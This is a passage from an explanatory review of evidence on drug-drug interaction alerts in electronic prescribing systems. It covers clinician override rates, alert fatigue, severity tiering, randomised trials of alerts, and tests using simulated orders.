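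The standard was fairly lenient. For warfarin, an INR test within three weeks was enough, although a patient could finish a short course of antibiotics well before then. But the researchers could have missed tests that patients had outside the hospital network.

Prescribers kept promises to adjust the dose more often, in 21 of 35 cases. When prescribers chose "other" and left the explanation blank, the researchers found a possible reason in the notes in 70 of 80 cases, often that the patient had taken both drugs before. "Will monitor" led to a test in a smaller share of cases.

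Despite their experience, staff physicians carried out the intended action after 47% of their overrides, compared with 83% for nurses. The researchers did not adjust this comparison for the drugs involved, so the nurses' intended actions may have been easier to carry out.

Monitoring was much more common in Geneva, where 90% of the 154 patients had a heart tracing within a week of the alert. But only five tracings listed the QT risk as the reason. Hospital patients have tracings for many reasons, and the study had no comparison group without alerts. Simona and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 25% of patients outside intensive care had a tracing within a week of an interaction alert.

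Doctors changed treatment for only three of the 154 patients. All three had a QTc between 506 and 563 milliseconds, which doctors found because the alert had made them worry about the QT interval. The log recorded these alerts as overridden, but they may have prevented serious harm.

Doctors would probably monitor more patients if they could order the test from the alert. Otherwise, a doctor who chooses "will monitor" has to remember to place a separate order. Only one of Wright's ten sites had built this shortcut, and only for a few interactions.

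### Harm after overrides

Five of the 23 studies in the review by Poly and colleagues looked for harm, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides. One took place in intensive care units, where reviewers judged 82% of interaction overrides appropriate. The review reports 11.4 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts and 2.0 per 100 appropriate ones.

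At those rates, 1,000 overrides would be followed by about 37 adverse events, 21 after the 180 inappropriate overrides and 16 after the 820 appropriate ones. An inappropriate override was far more likely to be followed by an adverse event, but more than 40% of the events would still follow overrides that the reviewers judged appropriate.

The reviewers' method partly explains the difference. Most of the interaction alerts concerned drugs that lengthen the QT interval. The reviewers considered the patient's earlier QTc when they judged an override, and counted a QTc above 500 milliseconds as an adverse event. A patient who started with a long QTc was therefore more likely to have both an "inappropriate" override and a recorded harm. Across all types of alert, the reviewers classed only four of 56 events as definitely caused by a drug.

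Other intensive care studies found few adverse drug events. Wong, Amato and Seger (2017), in *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides*, started from more than 47,000 overridden alerts and identified seven such events, which were more likely after mistaken overrides. The comparison of Brigham and Women's two record systems found no harm in 43 cases where clinicians overrode an alert for a "contraindicated" combination and the patient received both drugs.

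Forty-three cases are too few to rule out a substantial risk. Even if each had involved a different patient, a true rate of up to about 7% could still have produced no events, and some of the 43 were repeats. Nearly half involved raised levels of a statin, and the resulting muscle damage may take longer to appear than a typical stay in intensive care. Intensive care staff also watch patients closely, so the same override could be more dangerous for someone at home.

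Another approach starts with patients who received a risky combination, whether or not an alert appeared. *Adverse drug events caused by three high-risk drug-drug interactions* (2023) did this with records from intensive care units at ten Dutch hospitals. It found 32,820 patients who had received at least one combination that can raise the INR, injure the kidneys or lengthen the QT interval. Computer rules flagged 1,141 of them as possibly harmed. Experts reviewed the charts of 237 of these patients and concluded that 155 (65.4%) had suffered an adverse event from the interaction.

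The 65% figure comes from patients the computer had already selected as most likely to have been harmed, so it is not the risk from the combinations. If the same share held for all 1,141, about 750 patients would have been harmed, or 2.3% of those who received a risky combination. The true figure could be higher, because the computer rules may have missed some cases. Roughly 98% of patients who received a risky combination may therefore have escaped recognisable harm, though the combinations were still worth worrying about. The experts judged 75.5% of the events preventable and about half of them serious or worse.

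### Alert fatigue or good judgement

Researchers often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, but they rarely measure it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues searched 22 systematic reviews for a definition precise enough to tell whether fatigue was present (*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, 2026). They found one, which used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue. Only three of the reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate.

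Ray's group proposes instead to measure fatigue by a sustained, statistically significant fall in the share of alerts that clinicians handle appropriately. Researchers would compare this share with an earlier baseline and adjust for other influences, such as workload. Suppose doctors handle 85% of alerts appropriately in the first three months and 70% a year later, although the alerts and the workload haven't changed. That fall would indicate fatigue. If doctors had handled only 70% appropriately from the start, confusing alerts or poor judgement would be a more likely explanation.

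Nobody has yet validated this measure. It would be hard to use in many hospitals because doctors who have seen alerts for years may already be tired of them when the baseline period begins. Researchers would also need consistent criteria for an appropriate response, which existing studies lack.

Ray and colleagues also suggest comparing override rates across different kinds of alert. Fatigued doctors should override all kinds at similar rates, while doctors who consider each warning should override some kinds much more often than others. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that doctors overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening allergic reactions and 98.9% of alerts about milder ones. These similar rates suggest fatigue, but careful doctors would produce the same figures if nearly all the alerts in both groups were false.

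Some of the best evidence on alert volume comes from a change of record system at Brigham and Women's. The old system used a list of interactions that the hospital had refined over many years, while the new one used a commercial table without that tailoring. Overridden interaction alerts rose from 326 to 4,566 in comparable three-month periods, and the override rate rose from 72.9% to 97.0%. For three groups of alerts about QT-lengthening drugs that appeared in both systems, the combined override rate rose from 70% to 95%. Wong and colleagues see this as support for alert fatigue, because they would have expected doctors to respond to the same interactions the same way.

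Doctors heeded 54 of the 180 QT alerts in the old system and 48 of the 979 in the new one. They acted on about as many alerts as before, but saw more than five times as many. If the additional alerts were mostly repeats or weaker matches, doctors may still have recognised the important ones. The new system also showed all the alerts together when the doctor signed the orders, and let the doctor dismiss several at once. Either change could have raised the override rate without any loss of attention.

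A Japanese hospital provides better evidence that many overrides are deliberate. Its doctors could override an alert about a contraindicated combination only by contacting a pharmacist, who explained the danger and gave them a password that changed daily. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* reports that they still overrode 65.3% of the alerts. These doctors could not have clicked past the warning without noticing it, though some may have made the wrong decision.

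Fatigue and good judgement can both contribute to an override rate. If most alerts are irrelevant, a doctor has good reason to reject them, and may then start rejecting the rest without reading them. Removing irrelevant alerts would reduce both kinds of override. But Ray's group warns that if doctors are underestimating a real danger, making alerts more selective could remove warnings they need. In that case, a clearer explanation of the danger would be more useful.

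The Boston-area primary care practices had already removed many poor alerts, and their table contained only about 5,000 interaction rules. Slight's group studied 24,849 interaction alerts that 1,718 prescribers received over three years, an average of about five per prescriber per year. Some prescribers saw many more, and all of them could also receive other kinds of alert. They still overrode 60% of the interaction alerts. The number of these alerts is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the overrides. The prescribers may have disagreed with the table or misjudged the risk.

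## Studies of ranking alerts by severity

*Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* describes tiering alerts by severity as one of the most important ways to reduce overrides. The best-known evidence for tiering comes from one Boston network of hospitals and clinics, and results elsewhere have been weaker.

### A three-level scheme

In 1996, the Partners HealthCare network introduced interaction alerts at one of its hospitals, Brigham and Women's. Doctors had to accept each alert's advice or type a reason for rejecting it. In 2001, the network introduced a version that used the same table of interactions but divided them into three levels of severity. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno 2006) describes the scheme and counts the alerts it produced in a year at 31 adult primary care practices.

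| Level | What the doctor must do | Example | Alerts in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hard stop) | Give up one of the two drugs | Sildenafil with a nitrate | 73 (0.4%) |
| 2 (interruption) | Give up one drug, or give a reason for keeping both | Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | 3,770 (22.7%) |
| 3 (passive) | Nothing | Lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, with spironolactone | 12,760 (76.9%) |

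At Level 1, the button for continuing with the new drug stays inactive until the doctor agrees to stop the old one. The software then writes the order to stop it, and the doctor must accept that order before going on. At Level 2, the doctor can pick a reason from a list or type one. Level 3 messages must not require keystrokes, so they have to fit into the free space on the prescribing screen. The 1,510 clinicians who received alerts got an average of 11 each during the year, but only two or three of those alerts interrupted them.

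A standing committee reviews the table, assigns the levels and seeks agreement from clinical leaders at each site. The *Criteria* paper found no consensus on how many levels to use or what to call them. The Department of Veterans Affairs used two, "critical" and "significant", and others have suggested five. One expert on the *Criteria* panel argued that an interaction should get a higher level if doctors have an easy alternative, because they have less reason to accept the risk.

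A hard stop applies the committee's judgement without exceptions. Prescribing nitrates with sildenafil caused 20 of the 73 hard stops, and doctors usually dropped the sildenafil. Yet Tilson's panel noted that doctors may consider giving the two drugs a day apart.

Mistakes at Level 3 are harder to notice. The level included 123 alerts about the statin atorvastatin with ketoconazole shampoo, which hardly justify an interruption. But it also included 559 about warfarin with aspirin, which can cause bleeding, and 230 about lisinopril with spironolactone, a potassium-raising pair of the kind described earlier. Paterno did not measure how doctors responded to Level 3 alerts, and left the question of whether these alerts have any effect to future research.

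### Two hospitals with the same table

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals over the same year. Both used the same checking service, but only one displayed its alerts in tiers. The hospital with tiers was probably Massachusetts General Hospital and the other the Brigham, because Paterno had proposed that comparison in 2006.

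| | Tiered hospital | Untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| Acceptance, all alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Acceptance, most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Acceptance, moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100% figure is weak evidence that the alerts persuaded doctors, because doctors at the tiered hospital could not keep both drugs. At the untiered hospital, doctors voluntarily gave up a drug in about a third of their responses to the same kind of alert. If doctors at the two hospitals would otherwise have behaved alike, the hard stop overruled those at the tiered hospital in about two-thirds of cases. Nobody reported how many of the overruled doctors had a good reason to keep both drugs. Hard stops can do harm. In one of the randomised trials in the next section, a near-hard stop delayed urgent treatment for four patients.

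Nearly all of the 19-point gap in overall acceptance comes from alerts that doctors at both hospitals could override. Hard stops made up only 0.2% of alerts, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin’ the Web* (2009), so they could have raised the overall rate by less than one percentage point.

The moderately severe alerts are therefore the better test of tiering. Patient Safety Solutions writes that the untiered hospital did not interrupt doctors at all, which would make this a comparison of interruptive and passive alerts. But that contradicts Paterno's 2006 description of the Brigham, where doctors had to answer every alert. If the untiered hospital was the Brigham, both hospitals interrupted doctors for moderately severe interactions, and the untiered one also interrupted them for minor ones. The result would then support the idea that doctors are more attentive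 when minor alerts don't interrupt them.

The comparison involves only two hospitals, which may have had different patients, doctors and habits. Without figures from before the tiers were introduced, we can't tell whether doctors at the tiered hospital had always accepted more alerts. The large number of alerts makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out existing differences between the hospitals. The study also measured whether doctors complied with alerts, not whether patients were safer.

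### When a severity grade makes little difference

Severity mattered much less in *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009), a study of 2,872 clinicians in Massachusetts, New Jersey and Pennsylvania who used the same electronic prescribing system. The clinicians accepted 10.4% of high-severity interaction alerts, 7.3% of moderate ones and 7.1% of low ones.

One possible explanation is that a severity label has little effect unless the alert also looks different and requires a different response. In Boston, the severity level determined both. *Factors influencing alert acceptance* (Seidling, Phansalkar and colleagues, 2011) examined this with a statistical model of 50,788 interaction alerts from three settings. Clinicians accepted 1.4% of the alerts that did not interrupt them. Among interruptive alerts, acceptance rose with the quality of the display (odds ratio 4.75) and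 with the severity level (1.74). If clinicians initially accepted 10% of alerts, an odds ratio of 4.75 would raise that to about 35%, and one of 1.74 to about 16%.

These figures favour the explanation, but the two ratios aren't directly comparable because display quality and severity are measured on different scales. With only three settings, it is also hard to separate the effect of a good display from other differences between the settings.

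Requiring a response does not by itself make an alert more effective. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (2010), an alert that required a response did no better than a passive one.

Doctors in the three-state study may also have learned little from the severity grades, because 61.6% of interaction alerts were graded high severity. In the Boston clinics, 0.4% were Level 1. Patient Safety Solutions suggests that the Boston table was also more clinically focused than the commercial one used in the three states.

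Doctors respond to more than the grade and the display. Acceptance of high-severity alerts in the three-state study ranged from 2.2% to 43.1%, depending on the classes of drug involved. Acceptance at the Boston clinics also varied widely within Level 2, where every alert required the same response. Doctors there accepted 28% of alerts about the immunosuppressant tacrolimus with the antifungal voriconazole, but 91% of alerts about sumatriptan with zolmitriptan, two similar migraine drugs that few patients need together. A transplant patient with a fungal infection may need both tacrolimus and voriconazole, and the doctor can adjust the dose.

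High acceptance doesn't prove that an alert's severity level is right, either. Doctors accepted 63% of alerts about taking the muscle relaxant cyclobenzaprine with the painkiller tramadol. Micromedex rated this interaction major because it may cause seizures, but another reference, *The Medical Letter*, listed no interaction. In 27 overrides for this pair, doctors gave the reason "Will adjust dose as recommended", although the alert recommended no dose.

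### Other influences on acceptance

*Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* (Bittmann, Haefeli and Seidling, 2022) reviewed 60 articles and identified 75 factors that might affect whether clinicians accept an alert. Only 35 had a statistically significant effect in any study, and 22 of those had been studied just once. Researchers had tested only 12 factors by changing them and measuring the effect. Three studies had examined tiering, including the one by Seidling's group.

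Two of the findings appear to conflict because they measure different things. Seidling's group found that clinicians were more likely to accept alerts that appeared frequently (odds ratio 1.30). In the three-state study, they were far less likely to accept an interaction alert if the patient had taken the drug before (odds ratio 0.03). Bittmann and colleagues treat both as results about repeated alerts, but the first is about how often an alert appears and the second is about the patient's history with the drug. A doctor who knows that a patient has tolerated a combination has a good reason to override the alert again, however common that alert is elsewhere.

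The review also describes a study in which adding potassium results to alerts lowered acceptance for patients at normal risk. This may have been an improvement, because a reassuring blood test can justify continuing both drugs, but a hospital that judged its alerts only by acceptance would count the change as a failure.

Clinicians' preferences can conflict with the evidence on passive alerts. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, hospital clinicians discussed many kinds of alerts. One suggested flags that show the information without interrupting work, and another wanted to handle alerts in batches. Either change would probably make the software less annoying. But if clinicians act on passive drug alerts as rarely as Seidling's group found, replacing the interruptive alert for a dangerous drug pair with a flag would remove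 most of the alert's protection.

### Interrupting doctors less often

The Boston network had already tried interrupting doctors only for critical and high-severity problems. *Computerized prescribing alerts can be designed to be widely accepted*, a US government summary of a 2006 study by Shah and colleagues, reports on six months of alerts at 31 primary care practices. Of the 18,115 alerts, 71% were passive, meaning they did not interrupt the clinician. Clinicians accepted 67% of the 5,182 that did, a much higher rate than earlier studies had found.

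That figure covers several kinds of alert, including warnings about pregnancy and existing diseases. For Level 2 drug interactions alone, Paterno reported an acceptance rate of 46% in the same network. Some overrides were compatible with the warning. The most common reason for overriding in the summary, at 42%, was that the patient was changing from one drug to the other.

Part of any such improvement is arithmetic, as in the earlier example of Hospital A.

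*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a more drastic cut at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore. Its commercial table graded interactions as contraindicated, severe, intermediate or mild. Bayview already hid the mild alerts, and in January 2014 it also switched off the intermediate ones, expecting to remove about 75% of its interaction alerts. The investigators compared the five months before and after the change. Many orders had triggered several alerts at once, so they also analysed orders with a single alert, where they could tell which warning the clinician had accepted.

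| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medication orders | 241,915 | 245,757 |
| Orders with any medication alert | 25.6% | 16.0% |
| Orders with alerts that clinicians erased | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| Orders with a single interaction alert | 19,217 | 4,461 |
| Single interaction alerts accepted | 398 (2.1%) | 175 (3.9%) |

The change prevented about 22,600 order interruptions in five months. Clinicians also erased fewer orders after an alert, roughly 2,910 compared with 3,280 before. That is about one fewer erased order for every 60 interruptions avoided, which might be worthwhile if most of the erased orders would have been harmless.

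Acceptance of single interaction alerts nearly doubled, but clinicians may not have paid more attention to them. If clinicians had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, and the number of severe alerts was the same in both periods, the table would show the same figures. The investigators could not separate the two grades in the earlier data, and they acknowledge that acceptance of severe alerts alone might not have improved.

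Acceptance of the other alerts is a better test of whether the cut relieved alert fatigue, and it improved little if at all. Acceptance of single alerts about duplicate drugs stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of drug allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. The fall may reflect a change in the mix of orders, because an allergy alert that once appeared beside an alert for an intermediate interaction now appeared alone.

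The remaining alerts also looked the same as before. Bayview showed interaction, allergy and duplicate warnings in one window when the doctor signed the orders, all in the same font and colour. The doctor had to click a "Details" button to see how severe an interaction was. The cut therefore tested removing alerts without the clearer display that went with tiering in Boston.

### Which hazards lost their warnings

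The Bayview study did not measure harm to patients, and it acknowledges that the hospital may have switched off important warnings. Clinicians had removed orders in response to some of the eliminated alerts, but nobody checked whether removing those orders had prevented harm.

Where severity grades have little effect on acceptance, as in the three-state study, such a cut could remove many of the alerts that clinicians accept. Out of every 1,000 interaction alerts in that study, about 616 were high severity, and clinicians accepted 64 of them. They also accepted about 28 of the other 384. Switching off the moderate and low grades would remove 38% of all alerts, but also 30% of the accepted ones.

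Pharmacy Times' *Reducing Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007) says that pharmacists' most common response to excessive alerts was perhaps to choose which severity levels to keep and turn off the rest. It calls this "very risky" because the checker then misses more real interactions. The risk also depends on which interaction table the checker uses, since publishers often grade the same drug pair differently. Shareef and colleagues still recommend tiering alerts by severity, along with alerts that take account of a patient's age, other illnesses, and kidney and liver function.

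A hospital can also review alerts individually. *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels* (Parke, Santiago and colleagues, 2015) describes an expert panel that lowered the severity grades of 99 of the 201 most frequent interaction alerts at a medical center. Overrides that pharmacists marked "not clinically significant" fell by 22%. This is one of the few studies that checked for harm, and it found no significant change in reported medication errors related to important interactions. But the follow-up lasted only a month, and staff don't notice or report every error, so a small increase in serious errors could easily have gone undetected.

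A few alerts often account for a large share of overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an institution with about 1,500 different interruptive alerts, which covered much more than drug interactions. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides.

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found that one combination, a newer anticoagulant pill with an injected heparin, caused 49.8% of the alerts about very severe interactions. Switching off this alert would be dangerous, because both drugs slow clotting and a patient who receives them together can bleed. But the study also found that the checker caused false alarms by looking for interacting drugs over too long a period. Such a checker can warn about two drugs even when the doctor has stopped one before starting the other.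 Shortening that period could remove many of the false alarms and still warn doctors about patients who are due to receive both drugs at once.

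## Randomised trials of interaction alerts

In the studies of tiering, hospitals chose which alerts to show, so the results could reflect existing differences between hospitals or periods. Researchers can remove most of that doubt by assigning alerts at random, but few have done so for drug interactions. An alert prevents harm only if the doctor changes the order, the patient avoids taking the two drugs together, and the combination would have hurt that patient. The trials measure different outcomes, and most of the evidence is about the first two conditions.

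### A near-hard stop in Philadelphia

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert for the combination of warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can make warfarin build up and cause bleeding. The trial began at two hospitals in August 2006. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how it worked.

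The researchers randomly divided nearly 2,000 clinicians, almost all of them doctors in training, into two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned any clinician who ordered both drugs, which was the hospitals' usual practice. In the other group, the software blocked the order. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get past it, but only in deliberately inconvenient ways. They had to either phone the pharmacy or enter that the antibiotic was for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. They gave that reason for only seven alerts.

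The software issued 194 alerts, and 148 orders in the control group would have triggered the same one. The researchers counted a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. That happened after 57.2% of the alerts, compared with 13.5% of the control orders. The block therefore roughly halved the share of orders that clinicians persisted with, from 86.5% to 42.8%. The 88% reduction that Strom and Schinnar report comes from an odds ratio (0.12, confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33), which exaggerates changes in outcomes as common as this one.

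Even a halving is a large effect for an alert, but the evidence for it is thinner than one might expect from a trial of 2,000 clinicians. Only 55 clinicians triggered the 194 alerts, which involved 52 patients, so the average patient accounted for almost four alerts. The 10-minute limit may also have favoured the block, because a pharmacist's phone call could easily come later than that, and an order cancelled after the call would still count as a failure. Clinicians in the two groups worked in the same hospitals, so a blocked clinician could in principle have asked a colleague in the control group to place the order.

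The block worked best in its first three months, and its effect then declined steadily. It was still outperforming the phone calls when the trial ended at six months, but its effect might be much smaller in a hospital that kept it for years.

### When the blocked order is the right one

The university's ethics board was at first so sure that the block would work that it questioned whether the researchers could fairly leave the control group without it. It eventually approved the trial on condition that they checked for problems every month. The board later stopped the trial early because the block had interfered with the treatment of four patients:

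- One patient got the antibiotic three days late.
- A critically ill patient did not get the antibiotic as preventive treatment.
- One patient got warfarin a day late.
- Another patient got warfarin three days late.

Reviewers found no infection or clot that these delays could have caused. But the delays affected four of 52 patients, and a longer trial would probably have produced more delays, some of them harmful.

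The alert's wording may have contributed. It prohibited the combination "except in cases of urgent need for the TMP/Sulfa" (the antibiotic), with no exception for patients who urgently needed warfarin. If the patient was already on the antibiotic, the alert instructed the doctor to stop it, after which the warfarin order would go through. That is poor advice for a patient who needs both drugs, and the alert didn't mention the option of giving both with an early INR test.

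Better exceptions might not have prevented every delay, because a doctor who reads that a combination is "completely prohibited" may give up even when an exception applies. The software had an exception for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia, which may well have covered the critically ill patient who missed preventive treatment.

If the block worked as well per patient as it did per alert, it spared roughly 23 of the 52 patients the combination, with about one delayed or missed treatment for every six patients spared. If a delay were as harmful as a serious bleed, the block would be worthwhile only if more than one in six of the spared patients would otherwise have had such a bleed. Most delays are less serious, so the real threshold is lower. But the researchers did not check the records of patients who received both drugs to see who bled, and Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that they can't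 tell whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

After the trial, the hospitals went back to phone calls from pharmacists. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. A pharmacist can ask why a patient needs the combination, which a fixed message can't do. A hard stop is much safer for pairs that no patient should take together, but Tilson's panel noted that there are few such pairs.

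### Nine Dutch intensive care units

A larger trial in the Netherlands tested a shorter list of alerts rather than stronger alerts. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) set out the plan, and the results appeared in 2024.

Dutch hospitals mostly use a national interaction table called the G-standard, which pharmacists originally developed for patients outside hospital. It doesn't suit intensive care very well. Continuous monitoring makes some combinations acceptable there, but many of the patients have failing kidneys or livers, which makes other combinations more dangerous.

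The researchers asked a national panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists to choose the interactions that mattered. The candidates came from the G-standard and were selected by severity and how often they occurred in intensive care. The panel rated them in an online questionnaire and then met to discuss them. An interaction qualified if doctors should always avoid it, or if it required monitoring beyond what intensive care patients normally get. The software then stopped showing alerts for the interactions the panel rejected.

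Five of the nine units already had interaction alerts, and the researchers thought it would be unethical to take them away for the sake of a control group. They therefore used a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit eventually gets the new system but the units switch at different times, in random order. Here is a simplified version with three units:

| Unit | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
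|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | New | New | New |
| B | Old | Old | New | New |
| C | Old | Old | Old | New |

In month 2, researchers can compare unit A with units B and C. They can also compare each unit with itself before and after the switch. If a new treatment guideline changed prescribing everywhere in month 3, researchers running a simple before-and-after study might credit the alerts with that change, but here they can compare against unit C, which doesn't have the alerts yet. The analysis still has to adjust for time, because most of the "new" months come late in the trial. In the Dutch plan, one unit switched each month. Switching whole units also kept doctors with different alerts from working side by side, as they had in Philadelphia.

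The trial included 9,887 patients. High-risk combinations fell from an average of 35.6 per 1,000 doses of medicine before the switch to 26.2 afterwards, a drop of 26%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between units and patients, the drop was 12% (confidence interval 5% to 18%), so more than half of the apparent improvement came from something other than the new system.

The 12% is good evidence that the programme as a whole changed what patients received, but weaker evidence that a short list works better than a long one. Four of the units had no interaction alerts before the switch, so any improvement there shows only that some alerts are better than none. In the other five, doctors still got alerts about interactions that the panel had not assessed. Each unit also received training and two reports comparing its use of risky combinations with that of the other units. The reports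 came before the switch, but doctors may have remembered them afterwards.

*Arzneimittelinteraktionen bei kritisch Kranken* (Bellmann and Weiler, 2024), a German-language review of drug interactions in critically ill patients, also reports that patients spent less time in intensive care with the new alerts. Staff also appropriately monitored more of the risky combinations that patients did receive, which can protect patients who need both drugs.

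The shorter stay is harder to attribute to the alerts. The reduction may have been about three hours per patient, as explained below, and the Dutch chart review described earlier suggests that the alerts could account for little of it. Its experts judged that 19.3% of the adverse events they confirmed had lengthened the patient's stay. Applied to all the patients that the computer rules flagged, that comes to about 145 of the 85,422 patients with a potential interaction. Preventing 12% of those longer stays would help about one patient in 5,000. To lower the average stay by three hours, each patient helped would have to leave intensive care some 20 months earlier. The chart review covered only three kinds of interaction and surely missed some cases, but not nearly enough to explain a three-hour reduction. Chance or some other change in the units is a more likely explanation.

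### Eight studies of alerts and harm

The most thorough review of whether alerts help patients is *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, by Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025). They searched for randomised trials and prospective cohort studies (which follow groups of patients forward in time) from 1990 to the end of 2024. They found only eight studies, seven of them randomised, with 43,413 patients in total.

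| Outcome | Odds ratio with alerts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change in prescribing | 2.08 | 1.01 to 4.27 |
| Adverse interactions that the alerts targeted | 0.86 | 0.56 to 1.34 |
| Death | 1.94 | 0.88 to 4.29 |

The prescribing result suggests that alerts influence doctors, but the size of the effect is uncertain. If doctors changed 10% of risky orders without an alert, an odds ratio of 2.08 would raise that to about 19%. The low end of the interval would leave it at 10%, and the high end would raise it to 32%.

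The best estimate is a 14% reduction in the odds of harm from interactions, but the interval runs from a 44% reduction, which would be a major success, to a 34% increase. This result is as compatible with a useful benefit as with no effect, although results like it are often reported as "no effect". A modest benefit is about what we should expect. If doctors changed 19% of risky orders instead of 10%, the share they left unchanged would fall from 90% to 81%, and harm would fall by about 10%, assuming the changed orders were as dangerous as the rest. Alerts that worked exactly as hoped could therefore produce an odds ratio close to 0.86, but useless alerts could also produce one by chance.

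The death rate was 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without, but these figures rest on very few deaths. If the two groups were the same size and every study counted deaths, about 30 patients died with alerts and 15 without. The interval includes both a 12% reduction in the odds of death and a fourfold increase. It seems unlikely that alerts double mortality when they change only a minority of orders. Still, the Philadelphia trial showed one way an alert could kill a patient, so future trials should count missed and delayed treatment as carefully as interactions.

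Holbrook and colleagues conclude that the evidence continues to suggest "no major benefit" for the outcomes that matter to patients. This slightly overstates the finding, since the interval for harm includes a major benefit. Their other conclusion, that there is surprisingly little good research on such widely used software, is easier to accept.

### Whether the Dutch trial contradicts the review

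The Dutch trial met the review's requirements on date and design, but it may not have met the one on comparison. Holbrook and colleagues wanted to compare alerts with similar care without alerts, and five of the nine Dutch units had alerts from the start. The review may still have included the trial. One of the eight studies reported a stay three hours shorter with alerts, which Holbrook and colleagues call "possibly irrelevant", and this could be the Dutch result. But the calculation for deaths almost certainly excluded the Dutch patients, because far more than one in a thousand intensive care patients die.

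The trial and the review are compatible, whether or not the review included the trial. The Dutch researchers found that patients received 12% fewer risky combinations, and the review also found that alerts change prescribing. The review left the effect on harm uncertain, and the trial's result does not settle it. A 12% fall in risky combinations might prevent 12% of the harm, or less if doctors mostly avoided combinations that were easy to replace, or more if they avoided the most dangerous ones and monitored the rest.

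### Why trials struggle to measure harm

Harm from interactions is rare enough that even a good trial can miss a real benefit. In the Dutch chart review, about 2.3% of the patients who received a risky combination probably came to harm. If an alert system cut that by 12%, to 2.0%, a simple randomised trial would need about 44,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is twice as many as in all eight of the review's studies combined, and a trial that randomised whole hospital units would need even more.

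The difference is smaller still when the control group already has some protection. Strom's team also ran the trial mentioned earlier, in which an alert requiring a response did no better than a passive one at stopping orders for warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. According to *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the alerts requiring a response and 28% of the passive ones. The trial can't show whether either alert was better than none, because it had no group without alerts.

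Researchers often measure prescribing instead of harm because it changes more often and the data are easier to collect. But prescribing can improve without reducing harm. Young, Baysari and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic medical record-integrated opioid-related drug-drug interaction alerts and associated harm*, looked back at hospital patients' records and found that alerts about opioids reduced potential interactions, but not harm or the interactions that were clinically relevant for the patient. Counting only potential interactions would have made the alerts look successful.

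The best attempt to measure harm directly was a non-randomised study by Baysari, Li and colleagues, *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*. It compared five Australian hospitals before and after they introduced electronic records. Two of the hospitals switched on interaction alerts and three did not. Pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 patients' charts and found 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200 (0.5%) led to harm. The alerts made no significant difference to clinically relevant interactions or to harm.

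The three hospitals without alerts show why a control group is important. The share of their clinically relevant interactions that led to harm fell from 2.5% to 0.9% after they moved from paper to electronic records. If they had also switched on alerts, researchers might have attributed the fall to the alerts. The fall may also have been due to chance, since only 11 patients across both periods came to harm.

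The wider evidence on decision support has a similar gap. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for the US government, covers software that checks prescriptions for many kinds of problem, including interactions. It finds moderately certain evidence that such software reduces medication errors and less certain evidence that it reduces adverse drug events. But researchers have generally studied the benefits and harms in separate places, so the net effect is hard to work out.

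The Australian charts also suggest one reason alerts about pairs of drugs may do so little. In the hospitals without alerts, pharmacists judged only 27% of the potential interactions clinically relevant. In more than half of those, the patient was taking at least one other drug that added to the same effect, and a checker that looks only at pairs does not account for this added effect.

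## Tests of installed systems with simulated orders

One person can test in an afternoon whether a hospital's checker warns about a particular pair of drugs, whereas a trial that measures harm may need tens of thousands of patients. The tester creates a fictitious patient in the record system, adds simvastatin to the medication list, orders clarithromycin and notes what appears on the screen. The tester then cancels the order so that the pharmacy doesn't fill it. This is a seeded test, in which someone places a known hazard in the workflow to see whether the system or the person catches it.

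### Faults that tables and logs hide

Suppose the hospital's interaction table lists clarithromycin with simvastatin, but the pharmacy has just switched to a new brand of clarithromycin and nobody has linked that brand to its ingredient. An editor who audits the table will find the pair and see no problem. The alert log won't show the fault either, because it records only warnings that appeared. A simulated order for the new brand with simvastatin will reveal that the warning is missing, whichever step between the table and the screen has failed.

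Analysts can find some missing alerts by searching prescription records for dangerous pairs that triggered no warning. But that search finds only pairs that doctors have already prescribed, while a test with simulated orders can find the fault before any patient is exposed.

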